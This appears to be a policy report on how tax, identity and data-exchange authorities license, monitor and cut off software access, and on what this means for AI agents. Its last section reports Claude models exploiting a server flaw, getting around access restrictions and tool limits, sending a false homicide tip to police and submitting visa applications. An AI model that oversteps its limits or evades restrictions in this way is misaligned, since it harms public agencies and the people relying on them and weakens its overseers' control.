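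| Data | Desktop program | Automatic process |
|---|---|---|
| Connection method, device number, network addresses, time zone, operating system | Required | Required |
| The user's account names | Required | Required |
| Product name, version and licence | Required | Required |
| Details of the user's multi-factor login | Required | Not required |
| Screen size and window size | Required | Not required |

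With an AI agent, it is hard to decide who initiated the return. HMRC's *What you need to send* defines the originating device as the one that initiates an action. If a user's action waits on a server and is sent later in a batch, the software must still describe the user's device. Developers may use the shorter list only when users do not initiate the action.

Suppose the director tells her agent in July to file the VAT return when the quarter ends, and the agent files it from its operator's server in October. If her instruction initiated the return, the operator should describe the phone she used in July, but HMRC can learn nothing from that about the figures the agent chose in October. If the agent initiated the return, the operator should describe its own server. The device data would then look the same for all the operator's clients, so HMRC could no longer use it to tell the director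 from a thief.

An agent could also run an ordinary desktop program on a rented virtual machine. HMRC accepts that the originating device may be a remote hosted desktop. Such a machine has a real screen and window size even when nobody is looking at it. HMRC's *Getting it right* describes automated tests of the data's format and manual tests of whether the values are realistic, and data from this machine could pass both.

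None of the 14 items shows whether an AI model prepared the return. The product's name and version come closest, but it is unclear whether a developer must report a new version after switching to another company's AI model. HMRC could add a connection method for AI agents and require operators to name the model. It has changed the list before, most recently when it replaced the legal directions in 2023. Only honest operators would comply, but their data would let HMRC compare the error rates of agents and people.

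In its *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, published in January 2026, HMRC says that tax software that uses AI should support human judgment without replacing it, and should prompt users to check the results where needed. An agent that files unattended does not fit these guidelines well, and HMRC cannot reliably detect unattended filing from the device data.

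### Fines, removal and a fraud through taxpayers' accounts

HMRC emails developers each month about problems with their data. It may fine a developer or block the software if the data is still wrong or missing after the two have discussed it. The fine is at most £3,000 per product per year, and the developer can appeal. For a firm with 8,000 clients, that is less than 38p per client. Losing access is far more serious, because the firm could no longer file for any of them.

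In its 2026 papers on software, HMRC does not state how many developers it has fined or removed, or how much fraud the device data has prevented. If sanctions are rare, the published record does not show whether that is because developers usually comply or because HMRC is reluctant to cut off their customers.

One large fraud did not depend on approved software. In June 2025 HMRC told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that criminals had used personal details from phishing and other sources to enter the online accounts of about 100,000 taxpayers, or to open new ones in their names, and had obtained £47 million in income tax refunds. HMRC locked the accounts and said that the taxpayers had lost no money. The average was £470 per account, small enough to look like an ordinary refund.

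The criminals did not need to apply for live access or pass a security review, because HMRC's website treated them as the taxpayers whose details they held. Stricter rules for developers would not have stopped them. An AI agent that uses its owner's login gets in the same way, but with the owner's permission.

HMRC's restated policy of May 2026 prohibits sharing login details and using software that imitates a person on its website. HMRC warns that it may block accounts where it detects unsafe access. It acknowledges that some tax advisers automate the website because its interfaces do not offer the data they need. These advisers have a reason to switch once the interfaces provide that data, but the criminals behind the account fraud do not.

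### The American filing number

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) screens people as well as companies. A firm that wants to file returns for clients applies to become an authorised e-file provider. Its principals and the officials responsible for filing must be adults and either US citizens or permanent residents (IRS, 2024). They must also pass a suitability check for unfiled returns, unpaid taxes and criminal records. Anyone who is not a lawyer, certified accountant or other recognised professional has to give fingerprints. The IRS may take up to 45 days to approve an application, after which the firm receives an electronic filing identification number.

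The IRS exempts firms that only write tax software from its suitability check, though their products must pass tests for format and arithmetic errors. An AI company could therefore sell a tax agent to accountants without the IRS examining the company's owners. Accountants who filed returns with the agent would still need to pass the suitability check.

The IRS has a scale of sanctions for firms and individuals that break its rules:

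| Infraction | Effect on electronic filing, in the IRS's opinion | Usual sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Level One | Little or none | Written reprimand |
| Level Two | Adverse, or a Level One infraction that continues after notice | Suspension for one or two years |
| Level Three | Significantly adverse, or a Level Two infraction that continues after notice | Suspension for two years, or expulsion |

A suspension or expulsion usually takes effect 30 days after the IRS sends its letter. The firm can ask for a review during that time and can later appeal to an independent office. In serious cases, such as fraud or identity theft, the IRS can act immediately, and the sanction stays in force during the review. An expelled person can ask to return after five years.

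The IRS can also extend a sanction to other firms that involve the same people. This makes it harder for a banned owner to return with a new company, but only if the new application names that owner. The fingerprints and identity checks therefore matter more for keeping banned owners out than for deciding whom to admit.

The IRS rarely inspects providers. GAO found that it made about 650 monitoring visits in 2018, or about one for every 500 of the more than 325,000 providers. Inspectors could check whether filing cabinets were locked but lacked the expertise to check cybersecurity. Under the IRS (2025) manual for these visits, staff give priority to firms that are the subject of complaints, then to firms with earlier violations, and then to firms whose returns the system often rejects. They visit a random sample only if they have not met their target through other visits.

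This order makes sense for catching offenders, but only random visits could show how common violations are among all providers. A high rate of rejected returns can reveal careless software, but an AI agent that files correctly formatted returns with wrong figures would have a low rate.

### What the American audits found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, has repeatedly found gaps in the IRS's screening of e-file providers. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Approved Potentially Ineligible Applicants to be Authorized e-File Providers* (2026) covers about 116,000 applications the IRS accepted between January 2022 and March 2025. In a random sample of 138 officials from these applications, 14 had problems the IRS had not dealt with. Eight had not filed a return or had not arranged to pay a tax debt. For five others, the IRS had not followed up on a criminal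 record or had no fingerprints to check for one. The IRS had not verified the citizenship of the remaining official.

From this sample, TIGTA estimates that about 9,700 officials may have unresolved problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,387 to 15,648. The IRS told TIGTA that it still has no fingerprint images for about 94,000 participants. Since October 2010, the IRS has sent all new fingerprints for continuous criminal monitoring, but it let people who had joined earlier stay in the programme without that monitoring.

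The IRS has also had trouble withdrawing access. According to TIGTA's *Processes Do Not Always Ensure That Electronic Filing Identification Numbers Are Assigned* (2017), the agency's procedures did not always ensure that it deactivated filing numbers when required. A thief could exploit a number that stays active after its holder should have lost it.

TIGTA concluded that in fiscal year 2018 the checks had generally admitted only reputable people, although the IRS applied them inconsistently. The 10% in the recent sample overstates the danger to clients, because an accountant who is behind on her own taxes may still file her clients' returns honestly.

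Having an ineligible official does not necessarily mean that a firm files false returns. As early as January 2003, TIGTA recommended that the IRS measure how its monitoring affects compliance as well as how many visits it makes, according to TIGTA's *Hearing Before the Senate Finance Committee*. The 2026 evaluation still counts ineligible officials, and it does not compare fraud among firms that passed the checks with fraud among firms that should have failed. It therefore shows that the IRS enforces its entry rules imperfectly, but not how much fraud those rules prevent.

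### Security reviews in Australia

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) focuses on the security of the software. A software company must meet the requirements of the ATO's *Digital service provider Operational Security Framework* (2022) before it can use the office's digital services. The ATO set up the framework in response to known cases of misuse, including identity theft.

The ATO's requirements apply to any product that reads, stores, changes or routes tax, payroll or pension data through these services, including in-house tools and rebranded versions of another company's software. For payroll and pensions, they also cover products that reach the tax office through someone else's connection. An operator therefore cannot avoid the payroll requirements by having its agent hand the work to a company that has already met them. This partly solves the problem of the specialist agent that submits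 a return for the bakery's accounting company.

In May 2026 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) confirmed that a Pronto Software product had met 12 controls. ATO's *Digital Service Provider Operational Security Framework Letter of Confirmation* (2026) lists the controls, which include multi-factor login, audit logs, encryption, staff security and an independent security certificate. One control covers the product's supply chain, and another covers marketplaces for third-party add-ons. The marketplace control could become important because many AI agents may reach tax systems as add-ons to accounting software.

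The ATO sets stricter requirements for products that use riskier interfaces or hold more client records. One category, for example, has a threshold of 10,000 records for products that use only low-risk interfaces. Companies submit evidence for each new product and at annual reviews, using the ATO's *DSP Operational Security Framework Questionnaire* (2024).

An annual review suits accounting software because its security arrangements change slowly. But an agent's operator may replace its AI model several times a year, and none of the 12 controls would show whether the new model makes more tax mistakes. The audit logs would at least help an investigator find when the mistakes began.

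The main sanction for failing to meet the requirements is loss of access. It is unclear how often the tax office has disconnected a product or how the framework has affected fraud. Even a clear fall in refund fraud would be hard to attribute to the framework, because stronger taxpayer logins and better refund checks could have the same effect.

### Identity checks at the UK company registry

For most of its history, Companies House accepted correctly completed documents without checking whether they were true. In 2013 a businessman registered a company to expose this weakness, listing the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director without his knowledge. The government prosecuted the businessman, and in 2018 he had to pay more than £12,000 in fines and costs. It was the first conviction of its kind, which shows how little risk there had been in filing false information.

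A 2023 law gave Companies House the power, from March 2024, to question and reject suspicious filings and remove false information. The law also requires directors and the people who control companies to verify their identity. New directors have had to do so since 18 November 2025, and existing directors had a year from then to comply.

People can verify their identity directly with the government or through an authorised corporate service provider. The provider is typically an accountant, a solicitor or a firm that sets up companies, and it must be supervised for compliance with money-laundering rules. Companies House can suspend a provider or withdraw its authorisation. The law also allows for a later stage in which only authorised providers may file on behalf of others. A company that ran AI agents to file for customers would then need a money-laundering supervisor before it could start,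 a much higher barrier than HMRC's questions for developers.

A verified person receives a personal code to use in later filings. The code links each appointment to a real person but, like any identifier, cannot show who is using it. An agent with a director's code and the company's filing credentials can submit documents without a new check of the director's identity. Verification also does not stop someone from lending their name to a fraudulent company for a fee.

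It is too early to tell how much the checks have reduced false filings, because the transition for existing directors ended only in November 2026. The number of removals is a poor measure because Companies House had few powers to remove entries before 2024. A rise since then may reflect more enforcement rather than more fraud.

The number of new companies is also hard to interpret, because Companies House raised the fee for registering a company online from £12 to £50 in May 2024, and to £100 in February 2026. Setting up 500 shell companies once cost £6,000 and now costs £50,000, so a fall in their number could be due to the price alone. Companies House could better separate the effect of the price from other causes by investigating a random sample of new companies every year, the way TIGTA examined its 138 officials.

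### Firms with a business to lose

Exclusion deters a firm only if the firm would lose more from it than it gains from misconduct. Suppose an American tax-preparation firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year, so that a two-year suspension would cost it $400,000. If p is the probability that the IRS catches and suspends the firm, the expected cost of misconduct is

p × $400,000.

With p at one in 500, the rate of visits in 2018, the expected cost is only $800. The risk for a dishonest firm is higher than that, because clients complain and the IRS also looks for fraud in returns. If p were one in five, the expected cost would be $80,000, which would deter most firms from cheating on a few returns. But a fraudster who sets up a company purely to file false refund claims has no profits to lose, and even certain expulsion would cost little more than the price of setting up another company. Only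 prosecution or a check before payment is likely to stop this kind of fraud.

The threat is also weak against companies that are too large to suspend. GAO reports that 15 companies transmitted 98.8% of electronically filed US returns in 2018, almost nine million each on average. But with so few companies, the IRS can reach nearly all taxpayers by agreeing on security measures with them, and by 2018 these 15 had voluntarily adopted the first two years' worth of a common set of controls.

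A company that runs AI agents for paying customers is in much the same position as a tax software company, and an authority could apply its existing access rules to both with few changes. Amorelli's toolkit is different because each user runs it on their own computer. HMRC lets individuals identify themselves with a taxpayer reference when they apply for live access, but few would answer questions about encryption and breach reporting just to file their own return. They are more likely to let the agent use their ordinary login.

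The developer of an AI model may have no direct relationship with the tax authority. If the model makes mistakes, the authority can suspend the software firm that uses it, and the firm can switch to another model. A firm that could lose all its clients has a strong reason to test a model before adopting it. But its business may be worth very little to a developer with hundreds of millions of users, so the developer has much less reason to fix a fault that affects only tax returns.

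## What have identity and data-exchange systems learned from licensing access?

Tax authorities publish little about the firms they cut off. A better-documented case comes from India's identity authority, which suspended one of the country's largest mobile operators in December 2017. Estonia leaves decisions about suspending access to whoever owns the data, and the European Union will soon require services to register before they request data from people's digital wallets.

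### Who may query Aadhaar

Aadhaar is India's national identity system. It gives each resident a 12-digit number and holds their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph in a central database. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the system and licenses the firms that use it. The tiers appear in a 2021 audit, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*:

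| Tier | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authentication service agency | Carry other firms' requests to the central database |
| Authentication user agency | Ask whether a person's details match, and receive yes or no |
| e-KYC user agency | Receive the person's details and photograph |
| Sub-agency | Use Aadhaar through a firm that already has a licence |

"KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity check that banks and phone companies must make. A customer who wants a SIM card gives an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. UIDAI then sends the phone company the customer's name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph in a signed and encrypted file (Department of Telecommunications, 2021). Access to this data is more valuable than a yes-or-no answer about identity, and more open to misuse, so it makes sense to license the two separately.

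A licensed firm is responsible for the systems of its sub-agencies. UIDAI's *Circular 2 of 2025* (2025) also requires the firm to get approval before it appoints a sub-agency. A state could apply the same rules to operators of AI agents, so that a small operator could connect through a larger firm and the state would still know the operator's name.

### What Airtel did with a valid fingerprint

In 2017 Indian phone companies had to re-verify their existing customers, and many used Aadhaar to do so. Bharti Airtel's retailers used these checks to open accounts at the company's banking arm, Airtel Payments Bank, without customers' informed consent, according to Firstpost's *UIDAI suspends eKYC licence of Bharti Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank* (2017). Airtel's app also briefly displayed a pre-ticked consent box. The company denied wrongdoing.

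The new accounts diverted public money. Scroll.in's *UIDAI allows Airtel to resume verifying subscribers using Aadhaar, but with riders* explains that Aadhaar's payment system sends a subsidy to the last bank account linked to a person's number. Customers' cooking-gas subsidies therefore went to accounts they did not know they had. The Ministry of Petroleum and Natural Gas' *Gas subsidy through post offices* (2018) reports that officials traced most complaints about missing subsidies to Airtel accounts.

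By every estimate, the practice affected millions of people, but the figures differ. Firstpost first reported 470 million rupees in the accounts of 2.3 million customers. Scroll.in later reported 1.38 billion rupees (about $21 million) and 5.6 million customers, while The Hindu reported almost 1.68 billion rupees and more than 3.7 million customers.

The usual checks on a request would not have caught Airtel's misuse, because the firm had a licence, the customer was present and the fingerprint was real. Airtel misused the answer it received. UIDAI learned of the problem from complaints. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Siphoning off subsidy funds of subscribers* (2018), the minister responsible for UIDAI nevertheless told parliament that the affair had no impact on UIDAI's oversight. That is hard to accept, since millions of accounts had been opened before UIDAI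 stopped the practice.

### Three months of warnings and six days without access

UIDAI sent its first notice by 18 September 2017. Airtel replied that it had separated account opening from the SIM check. Complaints continued, so UIDAI sent a second notice on 24 November, and the company replied that it opened no account without consent and had added safeguards. On 15 December UIDAI suspended the e-KYC licence keys of both companies with immediate effect. In its order, UIDAI accused them of making "false statements" to "deceive and mislead" it.

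| Date | Mobile company | Payments bank |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2017 | Loses access | Loses access |
| 21 December 2017 | Regains temporary access, for SIM checks only | No access |
| January 2018 | Receives an extension to 31 March | No access |
| March 2018 | Regains access, with quarterly compliance reports | No access |
| July 2018 | Has access | Regains access |

Switching off a key is quick, but deciding to do it took 88 days from the first notice, and the practice had started before the notice. Most of the harm came before the cut-off, as in the earlier example of fraudulent filings.

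The suspension got results within a week, after two notices had failed. UIDAI would restore the mobile company's access only if 1.38 billion rupees of subsidies were moved back to customers' earlier accounts. Rathee reports in *Bharti Airtel can do e-KYC till January 10 with riders* that Airtel went further and asked the national payments body to reverse 1.91 billion rupees for 3 million customers, with interest at 7.25% a year. Airtel also had to text its customers about the reversal, which let them check that the money had been returned.

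The fines probably mattered less than the loss of access. UIDAI fined each company 12.7 million rupees, about $200,000 at the time. Together the two fines came to less than 2% of the subsidies Airtel had to return. The Reserve Bank of India (2018), the central bank, separately fined the payments bank 50 million rupees after its own inspection. For a phone company that had to verify its customers by a deadline, each day without access cost more than any of these fines.

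But the same deadline made Airtel, in effect, too large to exclude for long. Customers had until 31 March 2018 to link their phone numbers to Aadhaar, and Rathee's sources said that UIDAI restored access with this in mind. UIDAI therefore divided the permission by purpose. The mobile company could use Aadhaar to issue and verify SIM cards, but not to obtain consent for bank accounts or any other product. The payments bank, which customers could more easily do without, still had no access.

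BloombergQuint's *UIDAI Restores Airtel’s Authorisation For Aadhaar-Based e-KYC* (2018) reports that UIDAI then required quarterly reports from the mobile company. Airtel Payments Bank waited nearly seven months for approval to resume taking new customers, according to BloombergQuint's *Airtel Payments Bank Gets RBI, UIDAI Nod To Resume Taking New Customers* (2018). The central bank had also barred it from taking new customers during this time, so the case doesn't show what losing Aadhaar access alone would have done.

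The suspension itself caused innocent customers modest inconvenience. For six days they could not use Aadhaar to verify a SIM card with Airtel, and people who wanted an account at the payments bank could use another bank. The original harm was harder to repair because another 1.38 million account holders were already spending the subsidy from their new accounts, so Airtel left their payments where they were and had to offer them a way to switch back.

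This case was very favourable to the government because the firm was easy to identify, needed access urgently and had money to return. A fraudster with no business to protect would have taken the subsidies and left.

### Audits that few firms completed

The Airtel case might have frightened other licensed firms into following the rules. The best available evidence is the record of annual security audits, which every firm that queries Aadhaar must arrange. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India gives these figures:

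| Year | Firms licensed to query | Audited by an auditor the firm engaged | Audited by UIDAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 355 | 121 | 8 |
| 2017–18 | 308 | 110 | 29 |
| 2018–19 | 204 | 106 | 8 |

UIDAI told the auditor that compliance had improved steadily, from about 35% to 52%. The percentage rose because the list had a third fewer firms, while the number of audits that firms arranged fell from 110 to 106. The suspension of Airtel may have made other firms more careful, but it did not lead more of them to commission an audit.

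UIDAI could audit the firms itself but rarely did. In the last of these years it checked eight of 204, which is low for firms that handle fingerprints. Suspension is a weak threat if almost half of the firms can skip the audit that would reveal grounds for it. The auditor recommended that UIDAI consider suspending firms that miss their annual audit.

UIDAI did much better with a rule that its own system could enforce. In January 2017 it told firms that it would soon accept requests only from registered fingerprint readers, which encrypt the print inside the device so that the firm's software cannot store it. It also asked the firms to have their software audited, but none sent a report by the deadline. Once UIDAI blocked unregistered readers in April 2018, however, no firm could use one, regardless of its paperwork.

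Even this took ten months longer than planned, because UIDAI kept extending the deadline to avoid disrupting services. The delay covered the system's busiest period. Between April 2017 and March 2018, firms made nearly 3.85 billion e-KYC requests, more than three-quarters of all those since 2013. The auditor found no assurance that the software firms used for these requests could not store people's fingerprints. A tax authority that requires agents to use a new kind of credential will face the same choice between disrupting services that people rely on and continuing to allow the old access method while its use grows.

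### A court removes a whole class of users

On 26 September 2018, the Supreme Court of India upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but restricted who could use it. It struck down the part of the law that "enables body corporate and individual to seek authentication" (quoted in Founding Fuel's *The curious case of Section 57*). *India Supreme Court Rules Aadhar Constitutional, but Sets Limits* (Doshi, 2018) reported the same day that banks and phone companies could no longer rely on biometric checks.

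UIDAI gave phone companies until 15 October to submit a plan for leaving the system, and warned that it would otherwise cut them off without further notice. The Department of Telecommunications' *Discontinuation of Use of 'Aadhaar' e-KYC service* (2018) then ordered every operator to stop and to report compliance by 5 November. Nobody had to prove that a particular company had misused anything. The exclusion was more complete and more credible than Airtel's because the companies could not negotiate with UIDAI to regain access.

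Customers could still get a SIM card. The department let shops return to its earlier process, which used identity and address documents, and provisionally allowed a digital version proposed by the industry, which used a live photograph and scanned documents. These alternatives made it possible to exclude an entire industry from Aadhaar within weeks. They also make Aadhaar a weaker control point for SIM cards than a tax authority is for tax returns.

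Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let phone companies and banks use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed. The telecommunications department's 2021 rules make customers declare that they are using Aadhaar voluntarily and that the shop has told them about the two other ways to get a SIM card. The declaration at least addresses the failure in the Airtel case, although a retailer can still rush a customer through it.

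In January 2025 the government widened access by opening authentication to private firms for services in the public interest, including online shopping, travel and health, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). LiveLaw's *Centre Allows Private Entities To Use Aadhaar For Authentication* reports that a firm must first explain its needs to the relevant ministry or department. Over eight years, India licensed private firms, shut them out, let some back in and opened access to more. A company that builds an agent around a state interface would be wise to keep another way of serving its customers.

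### When the holder carries the data

India now also lets people prove facts about themselves without a query to the central database. Under UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2025), a person can keep a credential signed by UIDAI in a phone app and show all or part of it to an organisation such as a hotel. The hotel must register before it can accept the credential through the app. UIDAI can end the hotel's registration and, after a hearing, can penalise it for using the data unlawfully or refusing an inspection. The scheme began in January, and UIDAI had registered 300 such organisations by November 2026, according to Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026).

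This is better for privacy but gives UIDAI less control. Airtel stopped receiving data as soon as UIDAI switched off its key, but a hotel that loses its registration keeps the data it has already collected and can ask guests for a photocopy of their Aadhaar card. Many businesses already keep such copies, although the law forbids it. UIDAI hopes the app will reduce this. If it does, losing registration will matter more, because guests who are used to sharing only a name and photograph may refuse to hand over the whole card.

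### How X-Road divides the power to refuse

X-Road, Estonia's data-exchange layer, has no central database. For example, before a city council offers a child a nursery place, its software could query the population register through X-Road to confirm that the child lives in the city.

The council first joins X-Road as a member and sets up a security server, a gateway that handles its traffic. The council needs one certificate to identify its server to other servers and another to let the server sign messages in the council's name. RIA's *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* defines a certificate as an electronic document that links a public key to its owner's name and carries the issuer's signature.

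Even as a member, the council can query a service only after the owner of the population register adds the council's system to that service's list of clients. The owner can allow it to look up addresses but not to use a service that reveals a person's relatives. The council's server signs each query and sends it over an encrypted connection directly to the register's server. That server checks the signature, confirms that the certificate is still valid, looks for the council on the list, and then signs its reply. Both servers log the signed messages with a time stamp, so neither side can later deny what it sent or received.

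The Estonian Information System Authority runs the shared parts of X-Road, but message content does not pass through it. The state can therefore observe much less than it could through a central hub, which limits what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The power to block is also spread over many owners. The register's owner can cut the council off from one service without affecting its other connections. The Authority, however, can remove the council from the whole network, which would affect nearly everything the council does for its residents.

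An owner can change its list without telling the public, so it is hard to know how often members lose access or whether the risk of losing it makes them more careful. The threat should be more credible because an owner can withdraw one service without disrupting a whole city. If the council loses the address look-up, for example, parents will have to bring proof of residence until the council regains access.

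X-Road carries several billion queries a year, and Ilves notes that the overwhelming majority already go from one program to another. An AI agent inside the council would be one more such program. The register would receive a signed query from the council, with no indication of whether a clerk, an ordinary program or an AI model had decided to send it. The council has to control that itself and is responsible for the result. This arrangement suits an organisation that runs its own agents, but it doesn't help the bakery's director, whose agent is not a member of X-Road.

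### Three-quarters of a million cards

In late August 2017, researchers led from a Czech university warned Estonia that the chip in its newer identity cards generated weak keys. With enough computing power, someone could work out a card's private key from its public key, then log in or sign as the holder without the card or its PINs. The flaw affected about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

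The government told the public about the flaw on 5 September but left the cards working for another two months. It closed the public directory of keys to make an attack harder, while engineers prepared an update that people could install from home. On 3 November, after the researchers had published their findings, it suspended the certificates of all affected cards that holders had not updated. Services that checked a card's status then rejected the suspended cards. The authorities knew of no case of identity theft that used the flaw.

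This exclusion was unusually credible because the state cut off a large part of its own population. It could do so because it had already arranged for holders to restore access by updating their cards online or at a police office until the end of March 2018. Mobile-ID, which does not use the faulty chip, kept working throughout, and the cards remained valid as travel documents.

The suspension still affected people who had done nothing wrong. The update system could not handle everyone at once, so for the first weekend the government gave priority to about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors. Others had to wait or queue. If the government had suspended the cards in September, before the update existed, far more people would have lost access to public services, and for much longer.

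Suspension put no direct pressure on the cards' manufacturer, Gemalto. Estonia's police claimed €152 million from the company and settled in 2021 for €2.2 million, less than €3 for each affected card. A state that found a flaw in a widely used AI agent could be in the same position. It could cut off the agent's users within hours, but would need another way to make the developer pay for the disruption.

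### One request for each person

In July 2021 a man in Tallinn downloaded 286,438 photographs from Estonia's database of identity documents. He got them through an Information System Authority service that let people see their own document photo but did not properly check who was asking. He already had many names and personal codes, which are not secret in Estonia. He put them into false certificates, and the service accepted each certificate as proof that the person named in it had logged in.

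The database answered the requests because they came through the Authority's own service. Strict rules about which systems may connect do little good if an approved system fails to check its users. X-Road also depends on these checks, since a data owner trusts each member to know who is behind a query. A company operating agents for thousands of clients could create the same weakness with one poorly secured login page.

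A cap on requests per person would not have helped either, because the attacker needed only one photo of each person. A limit on total requests to the service would have worked much better. Few people need to see their own passport photo on a given day, so even a few thousand requests should have raised an alarm. The interior ministry's IT centre eventually noticed an unusual number of queries and alerted the Authority, which closed the service. Police arrested a suspect within days.

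Closing the service caused the public almost no disruption, since hardly anyone depended on it. But withdrawing access could not recover the photographs already taken. For that the state had to rely on the police, who found the files with the suspect and knew of no sign that he had passed them on. The documents stayed valid because nobody can log in or sign with the photographs alone. The same three weaknesses (public identifiers, a poor check and no overall limit) would have done far more harm if the service had released tax returns or medical records.

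### Registering the services that ask

EU law on digital identity wallets puts most of the duties on the service that requests the data, which it calls a relying party, and few on the person who shows it.

A car-rental firm that wants to check driving licences through the wallet must register in the country where it is established. It gives its name, registration number and contact details, states what it will use the wallet for, and lists the data it intends to request. It may not ask users for anything beyond that list, so a firm registered to see only driving licences and dates of birth may not request a customer's home address. Each country must publish its register in a form that programs can read.

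The firm then receives an access certificate that identifies it to the wallet. Countries may also issue a second certificate listing the registered data, so the wallet can check a request immediately. Without it, the wallet may have to consult the register. The wallet also records which services received which data, and lets the user report a suspicious request to the data protection authority. Many users will probably approve whatever appears on the screen, as Airtel's customers did, but the record would make a pattern of excessive requests easier to prove.

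Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of May 2025, the national registrar may suspend or cancel a service's registration if the service gave false information, asks for more data than it registered, or otherwise breaks the law. Before doing so, the registrar must weigh the effect on users and the cost of the disruption. It must inform the service and the issuer of the service's certificate within 24 hours, giving its reasons and the means of appeal, and the issuer then revokes the certificate. These rules put into law the balance that UIDAI had to improvise for Airtel in a week.

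As of early December 2026, the EU has not yet used its detailed procedure for excluding services. The registration rules apply from 24 December, around the deadline for each member state to offer a wallet. Banks and some other private services have roughly another year before they must accept one.

The threat of losing registration will probably be weak at first. A rental firm that loses its registration can ask customers to upload a photo of their licence, as it does today, and it will lose little business while few people use wallets. Exclusion will hurt more once customers expect to pay with a tap and share only two facts. But by then the largest services may have so many wallet users that a registrar hesitates to cut them off. Firms may also settle in countries with lenient registrars, because a registration in one member state works with wallets from all of them.

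Some operators of AI agents will fall under these rules. A company whose shopping agent requests proof of age from its user's wallet would have to register that request, as any other service would. An intermediary that collects wallet data on behalf of others also counts as a relying party. But an agent that only presents its owner's credentials to a shop or a tax office requests no wallet data, so its operator would not need to register.

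## What happens when an agent uses the public website without declaring itself?

A licence or registration covers only software that someone submits for approval. The public website is open to every taxpayer, and an agent can use it without its operator applying for anything. The service may then fail to detect that the user is software.

### What a login proves

When the bakery's director logs in to the tax authority's website, she confirms her identity once, perhaps with a PIN on her phone. The site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site uses the cookie to find her session and treats the request as hers. It does not check again who is at the keyboard, because few people would put up with entering a PIN at every click.

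If the director lets an agent operate her browser, its clicks produce the same kind of request as her own, with the same cookie, from the same computer. On a phone, an agent can call functions inside an app or use permissions the owner has already granted. Loosemore says that in these cases the service may receive the same account details and device signals as it would from the person. He advises organisations to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

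The session record is still useful evidence. It shows that the director logged in, and she probably chose to let the agent work in her account. But the authority cannot tell from it whether she saw the figures before the agent sent them. If she later disputes the return and blames the software, the record cannot be used to settle whether she is right.

It is also hard to say what counts as human action. A password manager fills in fields, and a blind user may work through a page with a screen reader. An agent might complete the whole return and leave the director to press the last button, but whether she approved the return matters more than who pressed it.

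Many services try to detect bots by looking for suspicious or unusually heavy traffic. This can catch a program that tries thousands of accounts in an hour, but an agent that files one return for one person generates little traffic. Even a good detector would flag many people by mistake. Suppose agents file 1% of a million returns, and a detector catches 90% of the agents while wrongly flagging 1% of human users. It would flag 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. The authority would have to tell the two groups apart, and would still not know which of the 9,000 agents had their owners' permission.

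### Two futures at once

Loosemore asks organisations to prepare for two futures. In the cooperative one, agents declare themselves, and a service can check who runs them and what their owners have allowed. In the messier one, many agents are practically indistinguishable from people, and these checks cover only agents whose operators choose or are required to take part.

Agents that identify themselves and agents that don't will probably coexist. Some agents that run in cloud browsers already sign their requests, while others work in the customer's own browser and carry no evidence that they are agents. A tax authority that prepared only for the first kind would have strong controls on honest operators and none on agents that don't identify themselves. If it prepared only for the second, it would have to treat every session with the same suspicion, and operators would gain nothing by signing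 their requests.

When an agent does not declare itself, the authority can still use its action limits, which protect the director whether a person or a program filled in the form. If the authority asks her to confirm an action, her answer is better evidence when it sends the question to a device that the agent does not operate.

### A murder tip and twenty visa applications

Some agents use government websites undeclared even though nobody decided to hide them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action that its Claude models had taken during tests and internal work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services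 to escape limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because some had asked it not to.

Philadelphia police said they were one of the recipients. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form for one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but the site contained no description. Anthropic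 had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police looked for it only after that, and found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

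In a similar case, Anthropic told the US State Department on 8 October that a model under test had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through the public form on the department's website, according to an official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had processed none of them. This is probably the case Fortune mentions in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government site when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

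Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This explanation doesn't fit the murder tip well, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, but the police received what looked like a witness statement.

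### Which control would have helped?

A rate limit would not have stopped the tip, since the model sent only one. Nineteen visa applications in a month are also too few to stand out on a form that people use worldwide. Revocation would not have helped either, because the model had no account or credential to revoke.

The police form accepted a tip with the name and contact fields empty. Requiring a login would probably have kept Claude off the form, because Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, but that requirement would also have put off witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

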